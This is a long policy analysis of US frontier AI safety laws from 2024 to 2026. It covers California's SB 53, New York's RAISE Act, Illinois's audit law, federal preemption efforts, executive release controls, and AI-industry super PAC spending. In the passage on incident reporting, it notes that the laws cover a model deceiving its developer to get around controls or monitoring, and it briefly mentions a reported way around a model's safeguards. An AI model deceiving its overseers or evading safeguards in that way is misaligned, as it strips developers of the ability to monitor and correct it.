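Wiener himself dropped liability first. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one of his posts announcing the July amendments with "No liability." After the 2024 campaign, opponents did not have to win that point again. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that industry complaints shifted to needless paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws, and that companies mostly raised them in Wiener's office instead of in opinion pieces.

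The audit requirement stayed in the bill longer. The summer version, one of the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company was substantially following its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the attorney general. Legislators deleted the requirement before the last major round of amendments, on September 5.

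According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they were responding to "opposition concerns". The committee gave the same reason for several other changes since it had first approved the bill:

- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
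- Most kinds of safety incident now had to cause actual harm before a company needed to report them.
- Assessments of models used internally became confidential.

The committee did not say which opponent had asked for which change. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The requests most likely came from the trade groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In a joint letter, these three welcomed the recent amendments but also asked, unsuccessfully, for at least 60 days to correct a violation, a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, and rules based on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue.

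The committee noted that the deleted audit provisions had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The report helped Wiener revive the subject, but a recommendation that industry groups disliked was still dropped.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told Wiener that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed, and that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The bill would require little new from a company that already published its safety framework, and it would hold that company's rivals to the same requirement.

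SB 53 drew much less organized opposition than SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered against SB 1047. The committee listed nine opponents of SB 53, four of which wanted amendments, but warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after late changes to the bill.

Yet the Senate vote on SB 53 was almost the same as the vote on SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final Senate vote as 29–8, compared with 30–9 for the earlier bill. The legislature had passed the stronger bill too, so the concessions mattered mainly because they made the new one acceptable to the governor.

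### The late change to whistleblower protection

The September amendments to SB 53 removed protections for contractors, which SB 1047 would have provided. They also replaced "employee" with "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

Suppose an engineer who works on making a model faster learns that the company has broken its safety framework. That violates SB 53, so California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer for reporting it to the state. If the framework is weak and the engineer instead finds a serious danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 would not protect the engineer for reporting it, although it would protect a member of the safety team. A contractor hired to attack the model and look for weaknesses would have neither protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes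 that AI companies often use contractors for this work.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticized the law's remedies, which do not include compensatory or punitive damages. It predicted that the law's many qualifications would make lawsuits long and expensive.

It is hard to find out why legislators narrowed the protection. In November 2025, Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The outlet requested legislative records, but a committee withheld any direct communication with Wiener's office. The law allowed the committee to withhold it but did not require it to.

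The trade groups argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal conduct. They also argued that research specialists disagree about what is risky, so nobody could tell in advance which reports would involve a "specific and substantial danger". This is a fair criticism of a vague standard, but it does not explain why safety researchers should be able to rely on the standard when the engineers who work beside them cannot.

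The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) offers a broader defense of laws like SB 53, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into a statute, where they might be obsolete within a year, but it does not support the narrower whistleblower protection. A law that relies on companies to describe their own conduct has a greater need for insiders who can report false or incomplete descriptions.

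### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. AI industry money later funded opposition to Bores's run for Congress.

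The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March, resembled SB 1047. It required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. Fines could reach 5% of a developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations.

Legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower section before they passed the bill in June, and replaced the percentages with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. But the June text, also published by the New York State Senate, still banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also applied to some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have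 covered some of the cheaper models that Newsom had said SB 1047 missed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an agreement with lawmakers to change it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes the procedure, called a chapter amendment, in which the legislature passes a second bill to revise a law the governor has just signed. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

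The second bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the central article of the RAISE Act with one that mostly follows SB 53, often word for word. It removed the release ban, the duty to install safeguards and the clause on distillation. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators had therefore dropped the audits before the bill reached Hochul, and the lower fines came out of negotiations with her. The drafts don't show who asked for the audits to be removed. SB 53 probably strengthened Hochul's position, because it gave her a ready-made text that another Democratic governor had signed and Anthropic had endorsed.

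New York kept or added some rules stricter than those in California's SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it.

The office can also write regulations and consider requiring companies to publish or report more. Over time this power may matter more than the fines, because the office can use it without a new vote in the legislature. But because the power covers information, it would be a weak basis for restoring something like the release ban.

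Accounts of the RAISE Act conflict on whether it requires audits. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that a qualified third party would have to review safety plans. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 contains a similar mistake about whistleblowers. It attributes protections to the RAISE Act that were no longer in the bill New York passed, and it links to an earlier version.

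The final text has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model, but no independent party has to check whether the developer is following the framework.

### Why Illinois could add audits

Illinois went further than California or New York and met less resistance. Its Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, 2026, after replacing the full text of an older bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The House passed it 110–0, and the legislature completed passage on May 29. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

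Most of Illinois's SB 315 comes from the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. The main addition is an annual independent audit, which had no equivalent in the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

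Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit works like this:

1. From January 2028, a large developer hires an auditor with experience in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
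3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any important failures, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

Much of this wording matches the audit clause that New York's legislators dropped in 2025. Legislators in one state can reuse the text of a provision that opponents defeated in another a year earlier.

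The audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a developer could pass with a weak framework or fail with an ambitious one. Even so, outsiders can learn from the audit that a company's published account is wrong, without waiting for a whistleblower or an accident.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic helps explain the unanimous vote, because a legislator who worried about harming AI companies could cite two of the largest in the bill's favor. TechNet objected, but a trade group's warning that a rule is unworkable is less convincing when leading developers say they can accept it. It also helped that Republicans did not make the bill a party issue. LegiScan's page, *IL SB0315* (2026), labels it "Broadly Bipartisan", and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) summarizes it without criticism.

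The California and New York laws also made the Illinois law easier for developers to accept, because a developer that complied with the first two would already have done most of what Illinois was asking. The audits would start eighteen months after the signing, and each developer would choose and pay its own auditor. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state's legislators had less reason than Newsom to fear losing jobs or tax revenue.

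These explanations overlap, and one vote is not enough to tell which mattered most. The support of OpenAI and Anthropic does suggest that the industry objected to audits in 2025 less strongly or less widely than California's legislators had assumed. Trade groups represent many companies and may defend a position that their largest members, or the developers a law would cover, have given up.

### The provisions compared

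The entries for SB 1047 describe the final bill that Newsom vetoed. Those for New York describe the law after Hochul's rewrite.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
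| Safety framework | Publish and follow, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, described "in detail" | Publish and follow, from 2028 |
| Testing | Assess before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish summaries of the company's own assessments | Same as California | Same as California, in machine-readable form |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down copies it controls | None | None | None |
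| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Same as New York |
| Liability for harm | State could sue for damages after a violation | No new liability | No new liability | No new liability |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York |
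| Start date | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Illinois also copied California's protection for "covered employees", which New York lacks. Under all three laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, but the laws do not stop an injured person from suing a developer under other laws.

### Verification returns in California

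In 2026 California returned to outside checks with two laws, SB 813 on independent verification and AB 1405 on AI auditors, both of which began as bills in 2025.

Senator Jerry McNerney's original SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage. This offered companies a reason to accept scrutiny, whereas SB 1047 had relied on requirements and penalties. But private certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and a certificate that meant little would then make it harder for an injured person to win in court.

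AB 1405 came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53. The 2025 version would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditor misconduct. AI auditing is a young profession without the established standards of accounting, which weakens any audit requirement, and rules of this kind address that problem. Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028, which it defines mostly by "demonstrated competence".

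### What has changed in practice

By December 2026, only California's frontier law, SB 53, had been in force long enough to affect companies' behavior, and it built on existing practices. The legislature wrote in the law that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some inconsistently. Most of them, but not Meta, had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Transformer, the code commits signatories to writing frameworks but not to publishing them in full.

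SB 53 therefore did more to change the legal status of these frameworks than to bring them into existence. Before 2026, a developer could quietly weaken or ignore its framework, with some harm to its reputation. It can still weaken the framework, but the law now requires it to publish the new version, explain any important change, and follow its own rules.

The maximum fine, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. A finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more through lost trust, and perhaps private lawsuits, than through fines.

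An early dispute showed how hard such a law can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Because the company writes its own framework, unclear wording can work in its favor, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court to read it differently.

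The public knows even less about incidents. Companies report them confidentially, and all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary by January 1, 2027. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's in 2029.

Those summaries may contain few cases, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered both events when they clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The new laws require a report before any harm occurs only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen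 outside a test designed to provoke it.

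## Preemption: moving the decision from the states to Washington

Congress could preempt the California, New York and Illinois laws, which means displacing them with a federal law. Under the Constitution, valid federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating certain subjects at all. A company that dislikes state AI laws would then have to persuade only Congress, which passes few laws, instead of fifty state legislatures.

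Preemption proposals differ in what would replace the state laws. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws for some years and need not replace them. A federal standard, or "ceiling", sets national rules that states may not exceed. A federal minimum, or "floor", sets national rules but lets states add stricter ones.

If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, New York would keep its 72-hour deadline under a federal floor, which allows stricter state rules, but lose it under a ceiling, which does not. If Congress passed only a moratorium on state rules, developers would not have to report to anyone.

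### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Republicans used a budget bill because senators cannot filibuster one. Each clause in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

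Large technology companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, wanted the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Child safety groups feared losing state rules on chatbots. Actors and musicians wanted to keep state laws against imitating a performer's voice. AI safety groups, including one that had co-sponsored SB 1047, wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier models. These groups had little else in common, but the moratorium was broad enough to threaten them all.

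Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, came close to saving the moratorium. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices. In late June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses, but she withdrew her support a day later, saying the exceptions were too weak. She and Maria Cantwell then led an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1 on July 1.

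That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was bound to fail, and other supporters probably did the same. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, the vote might have been close.

The companies lost partly because they needed Congress to pass a law, whereas against SOPA they had only needed it not to pass one. In 2025 the state laws were the existing rules, so each chance to block a bill in Congress helped keep them in place, as it had helped keep the export limits on encryption in the 1990s. Republican leaders also had almost no votes to spare. The Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and a clause that upset even two or three Republicans was not worth the risk.

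The companies also offered very little in exchange. Senators who cared about children or musicians would have had to give up state protections for a decade on the chance that Congress would replace them. And the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters tried again in November. House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so a clause attached to it can become law without a separate vote. President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

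Much the same coalition formed again, now joined by parents, faith leaders and unions. Republicans dropped the block on state AI laws from the defense bill in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in".

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one used indirect methods. Executive orders tell federal officials how to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given them, and state legislators and governors don't work for the president. California's SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down, a federal agency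 with authority from Congress issues a rule that displaces it, or California repeals it.

| Measure in the order | How it could affect a state law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force | Sue to have the law struck down | A court must find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | Pick targets for lawsuits and funding cuts | The list has no legal force |
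| Conditions on broadband money and other grants | Make the law expensive for the state | Agencies can add only conditions that Congress's statutes allow |
| A Federal Communications Commission standard for AI reporting and disclosure | Displace state transparency rules | Congress has not clearly given the commission power over AI models |
| A Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Argue that some state laws force AI models to deceive people | Courts can reject the commission's reading of its statute |

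The disclosure standard would most directly threaten the frontier laws, which consist mostly of transparency rules. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would have been unnecessary if the order itself could preempt state laws.

*Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, said that California laws were under threat, including those on the development of frontier models. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no sign that the administration had sued a state over AI or withheld money. The Justice Department did intervene in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because that law concerns bias, the case is a poor test of whether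 the frontier laws would survive.

State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's frontier law, told the Associated Press that her state is "pretty independent."

The White House may have had more success in private. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, whose governors had both spoken against preemption. The effect is hard to measure because legislators who drop a bill under such pressure have little reason to say so.

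### The patchwork argument

Trump's order justified preemption mainly by the burden of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which it said was hardest on startups. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Many states will regulate AI, and their rules will differ.
2. A developer with customers throughout the country has to follow all of them.
3. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size, so small firms suffer most.
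4. One national rule would cost less and protect the public about as well.
5. Congress should therefore displace the states' rules.

State rules for frontier models barely differ so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, the same revenue test and much of the same wording. A large developer could satisfy all three by adopting one safety framework, reporting every incident by the shortest deadline, hiring an auditor for Illinois, and keeping its filings current with agencies in New York and Illinois. No state forbids what another requires. The audit and filings cost money because those rules are stricter, and a company would also pay for them under a national law with the same requirements.

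*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that state laws were converging. The most ambitious state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. States that copy what the big developers already do will tend to pass similar laws.

The laws could still diverge. New York's new office can write regulations that the other two states lack, and more states may pass frontier laws. The first premise is also much stronger for other kinds of AI law. States have taken different approaches to chatbots, hiring software and algorithmic discrimination, so a company selling these products does face a patchwork of rules.

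The second premise is mostly true, because it is hard to offer a model online everywhere except California. But companies often follow one state's rules nationwide. In *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*, Axios expected them to treat California's rules as the de facto national standard. That makes a patchwork of state laws less burdensome, but it also means that California's legislators set the rules for Texans. Trump raised a related objection in his order, which accused states of regulating beyond their borders.

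The premise about small firms fails for the frontier laws because their main duties apply only to large developers. Startups would gain almost nothing if Congress displaced these laws. A House draft of June 2026 would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the three frontier laws most. But states could have kept their laws on how companies offer and use AI, which are the ones a startup with a chatbot has to follow.

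Whether a national rule would protect people as well as state laws do depends on what is in it, and the 2025 moratorium contained no protections. A national rule is also slow to correct because Congress has to pass every amendment, whereas Illinois passed an audit requirement about a year after New York's legislators had dropped theirs. The White House made a better argument in the framework it sent Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. That is a good reason to have a federal law, but the law could set a minimum standard and still let states go further.

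So the patchwork argument supports national rules for ordinary AI products better than it supports canceling the three frontier laws. The case for canceling them might become stronger in a few years if state laws diverge.

### The bills of 2026

Because preemption had failed in two must-pass bills, its supporters needed to pass it in an ordinary bill, which would require Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2026) argued that displacing state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

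The Trump administration's March framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI, including laws on developers' liability, and to create no new regulator. States could keep general laws against fraud, protections for children and consumers, and control over their own use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the plan, but that a lack of consensus could doom it.

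Blackburn had released her own draft of a national AI law two days before the framework came out. Her draft and the framework had similar aims but differed on liability and preemption, according to the law firm Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Although Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium, she evidently did not object to national rules as such.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states' defenders more. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years but borrowed most of their content. Its audit requirement went further than any state's. A large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois's auditors only check whether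 a company follows the law and its own framework.

Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders still objected to losing their powers. Prominent members of both parties harshly criticized the draft. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI recommended a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

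The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four colleagues, making three Republicans and three Democrats in all. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they again promised to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, added that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The sponsors were therefore no longer claiming that startups needed protection from this kind of rule.

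The new bill would displace state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. It did less for the people who most wanted frontier laws, because those laws address catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The group has said elsewhere that it would accept narrow preemption on certain conditions. By that summer, then, some of the old coalition had moved from opposing preemption to negotiating its terms.

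The bill tracker PolicyRisk listed no recorded votes on the FRONTIER Act in late August.

### Control over releases without a new law

While Congress debated, the executive branch began to influence which models companies could release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump rejected a draft order on the subject hours before he planned to sign it on May 21, 2026. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

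The draft executive order would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release. Industry representatives said this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and the version Trump signed on June 2 reduced the maximum to 30 days. Companies thus got the proposal changed in a few weeks without a hearing, a public letter or a vote.

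The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
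4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Including the clause gave up little because, as the legal site Just Security explained, the president could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and the order did not rely on one.

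Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control law to issue a directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both. Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, and officials had applied such laws to encryption software in the 1990s. Companies could still sell that software freely in the United States, but after the June directive Americans lost access to both models too. The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The settlement left the company and the administration in what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a fragile truce.

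OpenAI yielded to pressure from the administration before anyone issued an order. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations vetted by the government. It disagreed publicly, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the June decision had none of these qualities. It apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal test and no agreed threshold. Given the administration's poor relations with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell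 whether safety was the real motive.

In early June, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In 2024 the company had told Wiener to leave frontier AI to the federal government. In the June proposal it accepted the substance of the state laws but still wanted a single national version.

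The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable description of what happened in June, when one company lost the use of its best models and another restricted a release within two weeks. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot check whether a developer could safely refuse.

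In any case, the framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large gap because Chinese companies make many of the best open models and were never likely to cooperate voluntarily.

Technologists' usual methods work badly against this kind of control because there is no bill to amend, no committee chair to persuade and no public record of who asked for what. A company can sue, but the officials it sues may decide how soon it can release its next model. Developers therefore have a reason they didn't have in 2024 to want a statute, even a fairly strict one.

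### The Senate talks

In September Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating such a statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the bill based on two Senate aides and two other people. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

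The duty of care and the power to block a release resemble the two parts of SB 1047 that California, New York and Illinois all left out. If the Senate passed them together with preemption, companies would escape the states' rules by accepting stricter federal ones. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee markup planned for before the August recess, and no text had been published by mid-September. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

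Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, and they expire with the current Congress in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A bill setting one would still have to get past a Senate filibuster and Trump's veto.

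## Election spending as a threat to legislators

People who build and finance AI first spent heavily on congressional elections in the November 2026 midterms. Most of their money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Their most expensive fight was over a state legislator who had written an AI safety law.

A lobbyist who dislikes a bill tries to change its text or a few votes, and a legislator can satisfy the lobbyist by accepting an amendment. A super PAC instead tries to unseat the legislator, sometimes after the bill is settled. Unseating one legislator changes at most one vote, so spending millions on it makes most sense if other legislators are watching. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg,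 2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

If the threat of election spending works, a legislator drops a bill before introducing it, and opponents don't need a committee chair or a governor to stop it. The threat should weigh most on sponsors, because opponents can easily afford to attack the one or two people sponsoring a bill, while even $100 million wouldn't be enough to attack everyone who votes for a popular one.

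### The cryptocurrency precedent

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as closely following the cryptocurrency industry's example. That industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, put $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked critics.

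Fairshake's best-known target was Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat. When Brown lost, the group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*). Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points in the same election. But many legislators seem to have believed Fairshake's claim, and the threat to them depends on that belief.

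Fairshake also claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024. White explains that it gets such figures by giving fairly small sums to candidates who would win anyway. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million that year to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

### The two AI networks

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

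The super PAC has reported raising far less money to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) than it has announced. It reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, but told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. By March 31, 2026, the reported total was $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Four people had given more than 99% of that total. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

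*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group put its total that April at more than $140 million, including affiliates. Outsiders can't check that total because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The total may also include promises, which donors can break. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Still, the figure the group announces may matter more for frightening legislators than the one in its filings.

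Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs a network around the nonprofit Public First Action that exists to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The group told CNBC it had raised $80 million by the end of June, but it does not disclose its donors.

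Anthropic disclosed that its own gifts totaled $40 million by November (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift for educating the public can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

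The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both told CNBC they want some rules for AI, and their main dispute is over preemption. Even there, Carson called preemption natural if Congress passes a comprehensive law. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied opposing state laws, citing the group's support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

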